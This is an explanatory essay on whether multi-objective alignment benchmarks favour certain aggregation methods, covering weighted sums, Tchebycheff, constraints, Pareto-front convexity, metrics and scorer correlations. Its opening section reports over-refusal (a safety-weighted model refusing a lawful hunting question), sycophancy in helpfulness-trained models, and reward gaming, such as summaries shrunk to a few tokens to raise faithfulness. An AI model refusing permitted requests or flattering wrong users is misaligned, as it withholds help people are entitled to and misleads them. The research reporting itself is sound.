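# Whether multi-objective alignment benchmarks favour particular aggregation methods by construction

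## What these benchmarks measure and what an aggregation method does

Multi-objective alignment is the training of a language model on several goals at once, most often helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Ordinary alignment training uses a single rating for each answer. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model (a second neural network that predicts which answer people would prefer), and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers with a higher predicted rating. With several goals, each answer has several ratings, and an aggregation method is the rule for turning them into one direction of training. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods and compare them on benchmarks, which fix the test prompts and the way of scoring. Whether a benchmark's design favours particular methods depends on the details of both the methods and the benchmark.

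The goals need separate scores because improving one can worsen another. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, gives two examples: models trained purely for helpfulness tend to agree with users who are wrong, which makes them less honest, and models trained mainly for safety refuse harmless requests. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give a mild example of over-refusal. They trained one model that reads the desired balance between goals from its prompt, then asked it which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, rabbits, elk and others. At an even split, it gave much the same list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question." Hunting deer with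 a licence is lawful in much of the world, so the refusal withheld an answer for no clear benefit.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained a small model to summarise articles using a weighted sum of several qualities, including coverage (how much of the article a summary includes) and faithfulness (how well it sticks to the text). During training, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens (word fragments) to about 4. Faithfulness rose, presumably because such short summaries can say little that is false, while coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054 on a scale of 0 to 1.

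### Objectives, scorers, weights and the Pareto front

An objective is one quality that developers train and score a model on, such as helpfulness. A scorer is the reward model, classifier or judge that gives a response a number on one objective. In practice the scorer determines what the objective means, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They measure humour with a classifier for humorous text, and note that it favours brief, casual replies over long explanations. A model can therefore score higher on humour by writing shorter replies, without being funnier.

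A model's score on each objective is the average of a scorer's numbers over all test prompts, so each model is a point with one coordinate per objective. The weights, also called the preference vector, are non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and set how much each objective counts. The table shows four invented models, scored out of 10, for a user who puts 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness. For each objective, we multiply the weight by the model's shortfall from the best score among the four (9 for helpfulness, 8 for harmlessness). The last column gives the larger of the two results.

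| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum | Largest weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

Model C beats D on both objectives, so these two scores give no reason to pick D. Switching between any two of A, B and C raises one score and lowers the other. Those three lie on the Pareto front, the set of attainable score combinations in which no objective can rise without another falling. A combination is attainable if some allowed policy, meaning a rule for producing responses, reaches it.

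Evaluators must decide whether to allow mixture policies, which pick one of several models at random for each prompt. Tossing a fair coin between A and B gives average scores of 6 and 5, halfway between the two points and worse than C on both. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that randomising is sometimes unacceptable, since patients, for example, would probably object to a random choice of medicine. Where it is acceptable, allowing it changes the shape of the front, which determines how much of the front a weighted sum can reach.

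### The families of aggregation method

The oldest and simplest rule is the weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, which multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results, and trains the model to raise the total. In the RLHF version, the developer samples responses, computes the total for each, and shifts probability towards the responses with higher totals. Each weight setting needs its own training run, so Lee and colleagues needed about 102 GPU hours to cover eleven settings on one task. An objective can also get worse even if its weight is positive. Lu and Jiang prove that, for a small training step, an objective improves if responses with high totals also tend to score high on it, and gets worse if they tend to score low. In their mathematics experiment, a small model finished with an accuracy of 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone, and 0.359 when trained on a weighted sum of accuracy,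 clarity and conciseness.

The Tchebycheff method minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable scores. In the table it selects C, while the weighted sum selects A for the same user and weights. Lu and Jiang use a smoothed version, which they found was more stable and performed better than the classical one. It tracks the best return seen so far on each objective, puts more weight on the objective furthest below its best return, and trains on the weighted sum with these changing weights.

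Constraint methods maximise one objective and set a minimum or maximum for each of the others. The best-known example in Paunova's survey is Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on expected harm and increases the penalty on harm whenever that limit is exceeded. Lu and Jiang's mathematics version maximises accuracy and requires scores of at least 0.9 for both clarity and conciseness. The user supplies thresholds instead of weights.

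Gradient-balancing methods use the gradient of each objective, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise that objective fastest. MGDA (multiple-gradient descent algorithm) finds the weighted average of these gradients with the smallest length. Unless that average is zero, a small step along it improves every objective. GradNorm instead adjusts the objectives' weights so that no gradient dominates the others, taking into account how fast each objective is already improving. The basic form of MGDA takes no weights from the user and returns a single compromise model, so it fits awkwardly into any benchmark that tests each method on a list of weights.

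Merging methods need less training because the developer trains only one model per objective and combines the finished models on demand. Rewarded soups averages the models' parameters in proportion to the objectives' weights. Multi-objective decoding runs all the models and combines their predictions for each next token in the same proportions. Each original model optimises its own objective, but no training run optimises the blend, as Lee and colleagues observe. Experiments are therefore needed to show how well the blend performs at weights such as 0.7 and 0.3.

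The newest family trains one model that takes the weights as an input. The usual target is the average weighted sum over randomly drawn weights, so a single training run has to produce a model that works tolerably for every user. Lee and colleagues add a second procedure that keeps shifting the draw during training towards the weights on which the current model does worst. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the large language model unchanged and trains only a small reward model, conditioned on the weights, which steers the large model token by token. Its training target is also a weighted sum, but of prediction losses on preference data rather than scores on finished responses.

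Much of the difference between the methods is therefore in where and when they do the adding. The conditioned models and Lu and Jiang's version of Tchebycheff use weighted sums internally, and the merging methods add parameters or predictions using the same weights. This makes it hard to treat the weighted sum as one of six competing methods when judging a benchmark.

### One benchmark in five pieces

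Any comparison of these methods depends on the choice of prompts, scorers, weight grid, metric and baselines. The safety task on which Lin and colleagues tested PARM is a good example because later papers reuse it. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data split, scorers, weight grid and metrics. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses the same dataset and the same two metrics, and adds a third metric.

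The prompts come from PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a collection of question-and-answer items with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Lin and colleagues split it at random into 8,000 items for training, 500 for validation and 1,500 for testing. The test questions are red-teaming prompts, written to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help with insurance fraud. The two objectives conflict almost directly on a question like that, but not on a harmless one. Evaluations that share this dataset can still use different test prompts. *MAVIS* (2025) compares a rival method with PARM on the first 100 of the 1,500.

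One pretrained reward model scores helpfulness and another scores harmlessness. Both are public and come from the research group behind the dataset. Neither model scores honesty, and the third objective that Lin and colleagues add in a separate assistant task is humour.

The weight grid is the list of weight settings at which each method has to produce a model. Here it has 11 settings, from all harmlessness to all helpfulness in steps of 0.1. The problem does not require that spacing. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) uses six settings, in steps of 0.2, for its sensitivity tests on a safety task. The choice of grid matters more with three objectives. Lin and colleagues use 36 settings for the assistant task, and 30 of them give at least one objective a weight of zero. Five-sixths of any average over that grid therefore describes users who do not care at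 all about at least one of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

There are two metrics. The inner-product score, which the papers call mean inner product, is the weighted sum of a method's scores at each setting, averaged over the grid. Hypervolume is the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) of score space that the method's models dominate, measured from a fixed corner called the reference point. The invented models show how the two metrics differ. Suppose a method returns B to a user who cares only about harmlessness, C to a user with an even split, and A to a user who cares only about helpfulness. The inner-product score is the average of 8, 6.5 and 9, or 7.83. With the reference point at zero on both objectives, the hypervolume is 52, the area covered by three overlapping rectangles. If the method mistakenly swaps A and B, the user who wants only helpfulness gets the most cautious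 model. The hypervolume is still 52, because it does not depend on which weights produced which model, but the inner-product score drops to 3.83.

The baselines in the PARM comparison are rewarded soups, multi-objective decoding and GenARM, which trains one small steering model per objective and adds their outputs by weight. PARM beat all three on both metrics. The comparison omits weighted-sum training with a separate run per setting, which Lee and colleagues include in their own comparison as a reference for what a single model should match. It also omits Tchebycheff, constraint and gradient-balancing methods. All four methods tested, including PARM, form a linear combination using the user's weights, so the result does not show how any of them would compare with a different kind of rule.

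### What counts as built-in bias

Built-in bias is an advantage for one method that comes from a benchmark choice and disappears or reverses under another equally defensible choice. It can be tested by changing one of the five pieces while holding the competing methods fixed, then checking whether the lead remains. The table above gives a small example. For the user with weights 0.7 and 0.3, A beats C by 6.9 to 6.7 on the weighted sum, but C beats A by 1.4 to 1.8 on the largest weighted shortfall, where lower is better. A benchmark that scores by weighted sum will tend to favour methods that train on that sum, while one that scores by largest weighted shortfall will tend to favour Tchebycheff methods.

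"Equally defensible" only has meaning relative to what the benchmark is for. If users' satisfaction adds up across objectives, the weighted sum is the correct measure, A is the better model, and a method that finds A deserves its lead. Hayes and colleagues give the example of objectives that are quantities of goods traded on an open market, where total value is the sum of each good's price times its quantity. They argue that the choice of metric should start from what is known about the user's utility (the function that turns a set of scores into how well off the user is). They also note that if utility is known to be linear, hypervolume, the rival metric, gives credit for models that would make no such user better off.

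Helpfulness and harmlessness have no market prices. If someone would reject dangerous instructions at any level of helpfulness, a constraint describes their preferences better than a weighted sum. Lin and colleagues present the inner-product score as a measure of how closely responses match the stated weights. This assumes that satisfaction is additive, but they give no evidence from users that it is. Without such evidence, a largest-shortfall metric is about as well justified. An advantage that depends on choosing one of these metrics over the other is then a built-in bias, whether or not anyone intended it.

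Overfitting is a different fault, in which a model learns the quirks of a particular scorer or prompt set without improving on the quality the scorer is meant to measure. Lee and colleagues checked for this by rescoring each method's existing responses with reward models not used in training. Their own method still ranked first and the order of the top methods did not change, but the scores of Rewards-in-Context, a method that writes target scores into the prompt, collapsed. They conclude that it had overfitted to the reward models used in training.

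In principle, fresh prompts or a new scorer for the same quality can distinguish an overfitted model from an advantage built into the metric. The overfitted model's score will fall, but the built-in advantage will remain because the formula is unchanged. The test is less clear when the scorer is the choice in dispute, since replacing it can expose either fault. As a rule of thumb, overfitting is the more likely explanation when one trained model's score falls and those of its close relatives do not, while a drop across a whole family of methods suggests a fault in the benchmark.

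## Why averaged scores suit the weighted sum

A benchmark can favour the weighted sum before anyone chooses a metric, by averaging each model's scores on each objective. The inner-product score and hypervolume both start from these averages. If models can randomise their responses, as language models normally do, the attainable set of average scores is convex, and every point on the Pareto front of a convex set maximises some weighted sum. So with no other limits on the policy, a weighted sum can find every part of the front.

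Papers on multi-objective alignment often start from a claim that seems to count against the weighted sum. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that a weighted sum with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". This is correct as worded. A non-convex front has dents, and the points inside a dent maximise no weighted sum. The theorem matters for language models only if their fronts have dents.

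### Mixing two policies mixes their averages

Suppose a user asks a model how to open a locked door without the key, and the model can respond in three ways. A full answer gives working instructions and scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness. A refusal scores 0.1 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness. A partial answer, which explains roughly how locks work and recommends a locksmith, scores 0.45 on both.

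A policy for this prompt is a set of three probabilities that sum to 1. Its average helpfulness is

0.9 × P(full) + 0.1 × P(refusal) + 0.45 × P(partial)

and its average harmlessness has the same form with the other scores. Both averages are linear in the probabilities: each probability appears once, multiplied by a fixed number. More prompts and more possible responses make the sum longer without changing its form. Each term is the frequency of a prompt, times the probability of a response to it, times that response's score, and the policy controls only the middle factor.

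We can mix two policies by tossing a coin to decide which one responds. The probability of each response is then the weighted average of its probabilities under the two policies. The scores are linear in those probabilities, so they average in the same way. Always answering in full gives (0.9, 0.1) and always refusing gives (0.1, 0.9). A fair coin between them gives (0.5, 0.5), and a coin that picks the full answer 70% of the time gives (0.66, 0.34). The weights are the same for every objective, so the mixture lies on the line segment between the two original points. The attainable set therefore contains the whole segment between any two of its points, which makes it convex by definition. In this example it is a triangle with the three responses at its corners.

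A single language model can reproduce the coin toss even though it generates one token at a time, using a construction that Grand-Clément (2026) gives in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. At each step, the combined policy averages the two policies' probabilities for the next token, weighting each policy by how likely it was to have produced everything so far. If a response opens with an apology, the refusing policy gets nearly all the weight from then on. Multi-objective decoding combines its models in the same proportions at every token, so it produces a different policy, whose average scores need not fall on the line.

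It remains to get from a convex set to a weighted sum. Take any point on the Pareto front. No attainable point is better on both objectives, so the region above and to the right of it contains nothing attainable. That region is convex and so is the attainable set, and a straight line always fits between two convex sets that do not overlap. The line passes through the chosen point, with the whole attainable set on one side. It cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut into the empty region. Its equation is therefore

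w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness = constant

for some w between 0 and 1, and no attainable point gives a larger value of the left-hand side. The chosen point maximises the weighted sum with weights w and 1 − w. With three or more objectives, a flat plane replaces the line and the argument is otherwise unchanged.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits the convexity result for reinforcement learning to Lu, Herman and Yu's *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*. It adds that the attainable set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, when there are finitely many states and actions. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves the same for control problems that run indefinitely. In these problems,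 each corner comes from a deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), and the points along an edge come from mixing the two policies at its ends.

In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) observe that a full search for the Pareto front is necessary only when the user's utility may be non-linear and the policy must be deterministic. Otherwise it is enough to find the policies that maximise weighted sums, and to mix them if necessary. They say that, to their knowledge, nobody had made this explicit before.

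In the door example, the weighted sum loses nothing on average scores by never selecting the partial answer. With weight w on helpfulness, the full answer totals 0.1 + 0.8w, the refusal totals 0.9 − 0.8w, and the partial answer always totals 0.45. Either the full answer or the refusal totals at least 0.5 whatever w is, so no weights select the partial answer. This looks like the failure that critics describe, since the partial answer is the balanced one and neither of the others beats it on both objectives. But the coin toss does beat it on both, by 0.5 to 0.45, so the partial answer is not on the Pareto front once random policies count.

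### Ties, zero weights and the KL penalty

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for each Pareto point, but a user who states those weights may not get that point. In the door example, the front is the straight line from refusal to full answer, and every point on it has a weighted sum of 0.5 at equal weights. At any other weights, one end of the line has the highest sum. On the grid of eleven settings that Lin and colleagues used, exact weighted-sum training would return the refusal at the five settings with helpfulness weights below 0.5, an arbitrary mixture at 0.5, and the full answer at the five settings above it, so a user who puts 0.6 on helpfulness would get the same model as one who puts everything on it.

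Qiu and colleagues make this point with a two-response example, and prefer the Tchebycheff method because it gives the user finer control. The best attainable score on each objective here is 0.9. The Tchebycheff method minimises the largest weighted shortfall from 0.9, so a user with weight w on helpfulness gets the full answer with probability w. At w = 0.7, the average scores are 0.66 on helpfulness and 0.34 on the other objective, and both weighted shortfalls are 0.168. Each of the eleven settings then produces a different policy. The weighted sum can match this coverage if the developer mixes the two end policies afterwards, as Roijers and colleagues describe, but someone has to think of that extra step.

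Long flat stretches are probably uncommon when the prompts differ. For example, a milder question about resetting a forgotten phone passcode might score (0.8, 0.6) for a full answer and again (0.1, 0.9) for a refusal. The weighted sum switches from refusing to answering at a helpfulness weight of 0.3 for this question and 0.5 for the door question. Between those weights, the best policy answers the phone question and refuses the door question. Its average scores are (0.45, 0.75), well outside the line between refusing both and answering both. With thousands of prompts, each switching at its own weight, the front becomes a chain of very short edges that looks like a smooth outward curve, and a grid of weights selects a spread of different points on it.

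Zero weights cause a different problem. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, two responses score (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). They tie when all the weight is on the first objective, even though the second response scores higher on the other objective. Grand-Clément proves more generally that any policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal if every weight is positive. If some weights are zero, the policy is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy beats it on every objective at once. This problem affects the ends of a two-objective grid and most of Lin and colleagues' three-objective grid. At those settings, a method's score on an ignored objective depends on incidental factors such as the base model's tendencies. Replacing each zero with a small positive weight removes the problem.

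Developers rarely maximise the weighted sum alone. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual training target, which is the average weighted sum minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The exact solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(weighted score ÷ β), then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. The table applies this solution to the door example, assuming that the reference model gives each response a probability of one third and that β is 0.1.

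| Weight on helpfulness | Full answer | Refusal | Partial answer | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 38% | 23% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 68% | 14% | 18% | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 86% | 4% | 11% | 0.82 | 0.16 |

The penalty makes the best policy unique, so the policy now shifts smoothly as the weights change instead of jumping at equal weights. The partial answer appears fairly often because the reference model produces it and the penalty discourages dropping it.

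The trade-off also stays convex under the KL penalty. A mixture of two policies has a KL divergence from the reference model no larger than the weighted average of their divergences, using the same weights. The policies within any fixed KL divergence of the reference model therefore form a convex set, and so do their average scores. The penalty does complicate comparisons between methods. Benchmarks usually report raw averages, so a method that moves further from the reference model can show a better front than the weighted sum without being better at combining objectives.

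### Utility of averages and average of utilities

The coin toss beats the partial answer on both averages, but it is an odd way to treat people who are locked out, because half get instructions a burglar could use and the other half get a flat refusal. One way to express this objection is to judge each response by its worse score, so that a response counts as good only if it does reasonably well on both objectives.

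| Policy | Average scores | Equal-weight sum | Worse of the two averages | Average of the worse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always full answer | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always refuse | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always partial answer | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fair coin between full answer and refusal | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The last two columns both define utility as the worse of two scores, but a different policy is best in each because the order of operations differs. One column averages each score over responses and then takes the worse average. The other takes the worse score of each response and then averages. Hayes and colleagues call the first the scalarised expected returns (the utility of averages) and the second the expected scalarised returns (the average of utilities).

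In their example, a commuter with a flexible employer can make up for late days with early ones, and should judge a route by its average journey time. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter has to judge each journey separately, and a route that is fast on average but unreliable may be a bad choice. The two approaches agree whenever utility is linear, so the weighted sum needs only one column in the door example. They can differ when utility is non-linear.

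When users care about the utility of averages, policies trained on weighted sums are enough, even if the utility is far from linear. Luo and Pappas prove that for any utility that strictly improves when one objective improves and the others stay the same, some optimal policy is a mixture of deterministic Pareto-optimal policies, with no more policies in the mixture than there are objectives. With two objectives, the mixture needs at most two policies. The coin toss is such a mixture, and it has the best score in the column for the worse of the two averages.

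When users care about the average of utilities, the weighted sum can miss the best policy. A developer could still reach that policy, the partial answer, through ordinary single-objective training that rewards each response with its worse score. No weighted sum of the two original scores leads there, even though the set of attainable averages is still convex. This is because averaging each objective separately discards whether the same response was both helpful and harmless, which is what the user cares about.

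A person who asks a single question receives a single response, which points to the average of utilities, but a developer who answers for millions of conversations might reasonably prefer the utility of averages. The average harmlessness score is the right summary if the score is proportional to expected damage, because one very risky response can then add up to the same harm as several slightly risky ones. There is little reason to think that the output of a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons meets this condition. The inner-product score and hypervolume both take averages as their input, so a benchmark that uses them in effect adopts the developer's criterion. Hayes and colleagues report that the utility of averages is the more common criterion in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and that researchers have studied the average of utilities far less.

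The bias arises only when the compromise response falls below the line between the extremes. If the partial answer scored 0.6 on both objectives, the weighted sum would select it at any helpfulness weight between 0.375 and 0.625, and at equal weights it would come out best in every column of the table.

### Where the convexity proof stops

The proof assumes that the policy may be random, that the policy class contains every mixture of its members, that training finds the true maximum, and that the benchmark reports averages. Each assumption can fail for a language model.

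Random policies are the easiest to give up, because a developer can make a model always pick its most likely next token. Qiu and colleagues prove that a weighted sum can then miss Pareto-optimal policies. In the door example, all three responses would be on the front, with the partial answer in a dent. But a benchmark has many prompts, and a deterministic model can treat them differently. Given 1,500 questions like the one about the door, it could answer half in full and refuse the rest, averaging (0.5, 0.5) without any randomness. Roijers and colleagues describe a similar effect over time, in an example adapted from White (1982). Three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). An agent that must repeat one action forever cannot improve on (1, 1) in both objectives, but an agent that alternates between the first two can if its discount factor exceeds 0.5. Determinism therefore dents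 the front for a single prompt, but the dents largely average out over a test set.

Limits on the network are more serious, because a network may be unable to represent a mixture of two policies even if it can represent each one. This is more likely with an adapter, a small set of trainable parameters added to a frozen model. Suppose an adapter has, in effect, a single setting for caution, which moves the model from full answers through partial answers to refusals. Its attainable scores form a curve through (0.45, 0.45), which sags below the straight line between its ends. As the weights changed, training on a weighted sum would jump from one end of the curve to the other without stopping in between. A developer willing to deploy two settings and choose between them at random could reach the average scores on the straight line, so the sag matters only to a developer who must ship a single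 adapter.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu et al., 2023) studies this kind of limit theoretically, in a linear model shared between several prediction tasks. When the model is too small to fit all the tasks at once, a weighted sum of the losses generally cannot reach the whole front and tends to miss balanced solutions. This shows that limited capacity can cause dents in the front, but not that they occur in alignment, because large language models are neither linear nor small.

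A front can be free of dents even when the attainable set is not convex. Grand-Clément gives an example in which policies must use the same probabilities every time they return to a state, and the two objectives come from environments that respond differently to the same action. The attainable scores form a curve from (0, 4) to (1, 0), which is not a convex set. But the curve bulges outwards, passing through roughly (0.67, 2.67) where a straight line between its ends would pass through (0.67, 1.33), so a weighted sum can still find every point on it. Text generation does not involve differing environments, because adding a token produces the same text for every objective.

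A separate limit is that the theorem describes policies that maximise the weighted sum, while real training stops somewhere short of that. Lu and colleagues argue that no fixed weights can find the best trade-offs, because the relationship between a language model's parameters and its scores is highly non-linear and non-convex. That relationship is non-linear and non-convex in almost any neural network, including one trained on a single objective. It affects how hard good policies are to find, whereas a dent concerns which combinations of scores exist. Difficult training may well hurt the weighted sum, and may hurt it more than it hurts other methods, but that claim about optimisation needs its own evidence.

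Finally, some metrics are not averages, and the convexity argument does not apply to them because mixing policies does not move the score along a straight line. Suppose one policy always scores 0.9 on helpfulness and another always scores 0.1. A mixture that uses the first policy 60% of the time has an average of 0.58 but a median of 0.9. Measures of the worst few responses, which are natural for safety, are also nonlinear under mixing.

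### The evidence for dented fronts in language models

Lu and colleagues cite the survey by Roijers and colleagues and the guide by Hayes and colleagues to support "provably fails". Both groups write that weighted sums miss some Pareto-optimal policies, but that this stops mattering when policies may be random, because mixtures of the policies that weighted sums do find cover the front. Lu and colleagues train language models that sample their responses, so the cited works, if anything, support the weighted sum in this case.

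They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, using three sets of fixed weights and three reinforcement learning algorithms. Their hypervolume-guided method beat the fixed-weight baseline on all three measures in four of the nine comparisons. In the other five, it did better on some measures and worse on others. In the clearest case, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850, response length fell from 701 to 619 tokens, and clarity rose from 0.962 to 0.970.

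These improvements are real, but they are not evidence of a dent in the front. Grand-Clément's theorem establishes that a policy that actually maximises a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal whatever the front's shape, so no other policy can beat it on everything. If another model does, the baseline had not reached its maximum, at least on the scores that the benchmark reports. Comparisons among the baselines also suggest that they fell short. With two of the three algorithms, the run that put the least weight on accuracy was more accurate, more concise and clearer than both of the other fixed-weight runs. Some gaps are small enough to be noise, but fully trained maximisers would show this pattern only by chance.

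The design of the hypervolume-guided method supports the same conclusion. It keeps the user's weights fixed and multiplies the whole weighted sum by a common factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest version of the model has extended the front. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so the method's gains cannot come from reaching points that maximise no weighted sum. The paper's other method, which adjusts the weights during training, could in principle reach such points. However, its main result is again a front that dominates the fixed-weight baselines, which better optimisation would also produce.

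In *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) make the same claim about balanced solutions in non-convex regions, citing Sener and Koltun's 2018 paper on multi-task learning. Their toy problem has two losses that share a single best point, so it has no trade-off and no non-convex front. It measures how quickly each method approaches that point. Their variant of MGDA came within 0.01 of it in 265 steps and equal fixed weights took 1,201, while standard MGDA stalled before reaching it.

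Their language model experiment uses a language model to judge responses against high-scoring reference answers on four objectives. On the larger of their two models, their method beat equal weights by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points in net win rate (wins minus losses) on each objective. A small lead on every objective at a single weight setting cannot show the shape of a front. The convexity proof also does not strictly cover this experiment, because the training combines losses on preference pairs rather than average scores.

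Li and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues for the limits of weighted sums, and their own results show the shape of one front. They trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on a safety dataset. The version trained for helpfulness alone scored 9.52 on helpfulness and −11.77 on harmlessness, and the version trained for safety alone scored −7.21 and 13.05. Their balanced model scored 7.48 and 7.92. A random mixture of the two extreme models that matched the balanced model's helpfulness would score about −8.7 on harmlessness, more than 16 points lower. The front therefore bulges far outwards between its ends, which is the shape on which weighted sums work well, though it could still have smaller dents.

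On the other dataset, the model trained only for helpfulness scored 9.44 on helpfulness, while the balanced model scored 12.56. A model that had fully maximised helpfulness would have scored at least as high as the balanced one, so either its training fell short or the scores used in training differ from those used in the test. Both explanations are plausible, and neither involves dents in the Pareto front.

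Researchers in multi-task learning, where MGDA was popular before it reached alignment, have already had a similar dispute. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022) trained networks on the plain sum of the task losses, with standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques from single-task training. The plain sum matched or beat the more complex optimisers in popular supervised and reinforcement learning settings. They suggest that many of those optimisers work partly as regularisers, which would explain gains unrelated to the shape of the front.

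Evidence of a dent would require three trained models. Neither outer model would beat the middle one on every objective, but the middle one would lie below the straight line between them, and weighted-sum training could not produce it at any weights. None of the results above has that form. Even if someone found three such models, choosing between the outer two by coin toss would give better average scores than the middle one, so a benchmark that reports only averages would give no reason to prefer the middle one.

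## Choosing objectives, prompts and scorers

A benchmark can distinguish between aggregation methods only if its objectives conflict. If one model can reach the best attainable score on every objective, the weighted sum, the Tchebycheff method and a constraint method all have that model as a solution, and any gap between their results comes from how well training went. The designer largely determines how much the objectives conflict before training starts, by choosing the qualities to score, the prompts, and the models or formulas that do the scoring.

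### Correlated scorers shorten the front

Suppose a model can write 100 summaries of an article, and each of two scorers gives ten of them a score of 1 and the other 90 a score of 0. If the scorers agree on which ten get a 1, a model that always writes one of those ten scores 1 on both objectives, so the front is a single point and all sensible methods tie. If the scorers are independent, about one summary gets a 1 from both, and a model that finds it also suits every user. If the scorers oppose each other, their two groups of ten do not overlap, so each summary earns at most one point and the front is the whole line from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

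Independent scorers can still conflict when the developer limits how far training may move the model. If the reference model writes all 100 summaries equally often, a policy that picks evenly from the ten with full marks from one scorer has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. A policy that always writes the single summary with full marks from both has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. With a limit of 2.3, the developer can train a policy that always gets full marks from either scorer alone, but not from both.

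Real scorers give a range of numbers, and a simple model covers the cases in between. Assume that the reference model's scores on two objectives are jointly normal, with equal spreads and correlation ρ. The best policy under the KL penalty described in the previous section then shifts the average scores by the covariance matrix times the weights, divided by β, and leaves the spread unchanged. At any fixed KL divergence, scale the gains so that the largest possible gain on a single objective is 1. Putting all the weight on one objective then raises it by 1 and changes the other by ρ, while equal weights raise both by √((1 + ρ)/2).

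| Correlation | Gains with all weight on objective 1 | Gains with equal weights | Loss if a user who wants only objective 1 gets the equal-weights model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (1, 0.90) | (0.97, 0.97) | 0.03 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.29 |
| −0.19 | (1, −0.19) | (0.64, 0.64) | 0.36 |
| −0.65 | (1, −0.65) | (0.42, 0.42) | 0.58 |

When the objectives have a correlation of 0.9, a method that ignores the weights and always returns the equal-weights model would score almost as well as the best possible method. On the usual grid of 11 weight settings, its inner-product score would be 0.975, compared with a best possible score of 0.985. At a correlation of −0.65, the scores would be 0.42 and 0.68. A benchmark with strongly positively correlated objectives therefore has almost no power to detect whether a method follows the user's wishes.

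### Measured correlations

The two negative correlations in the table are close to ones that Lee and colleagues measured. They took responses from their starting model, before training it for either objective, and checked how often two scorers put a pair of responses in the same order, where chance agreement is 50%. They also computed the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

| Dataset | Scorers | Agreement | Rank correlation |
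|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | Humour, helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF | Humour, helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Reddit posts | Summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| Reddit posts | General quality, faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

The helpfulness and harmlessness scorers disagree on about three pairs in four. On the Reddit task, where the model summarises a post, one scorer predicts which summary people would prefer and the other penalises content the post does not support. The two agree at close to the chance rate.

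On that task, many of the 11 weight settings produced models that did worse on both objectives than a model from another setting. A model that truly maximises a weighted sum with positive weights is always Pareto optimal, so most of these dominated models must come from imperfect training. When the true trade-off is small, such training errors are large enough to hide it. The ranking of methods also changed, with the team's own method, MAESTRO, leading clearly on both BeaverTails pairs but on Reddit only level with Bone Soups (a variant of rewarded soups) on hypervolume and third on the inner-product score.

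The last row of the table is harder to explain. When Lee and colleagues replaced the summary scorer with a general-purpose reward model, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weight setting, and even training a separate weighted-sum model for each setting spread the results only slightly. They attribute this to the two scorers being nearly independent. But the correlation is almost the same in the row above, where MAESTRO's responses did change with the weights, so independence cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the starting model's summaries already scored close to the maximum, or the scores varied too little to overcome the KL penalty. In either case, training would hardly change the model, whatever the weights. To find the width of a front, a designer should therefore train one model per objective and measure how far apart their scores are.

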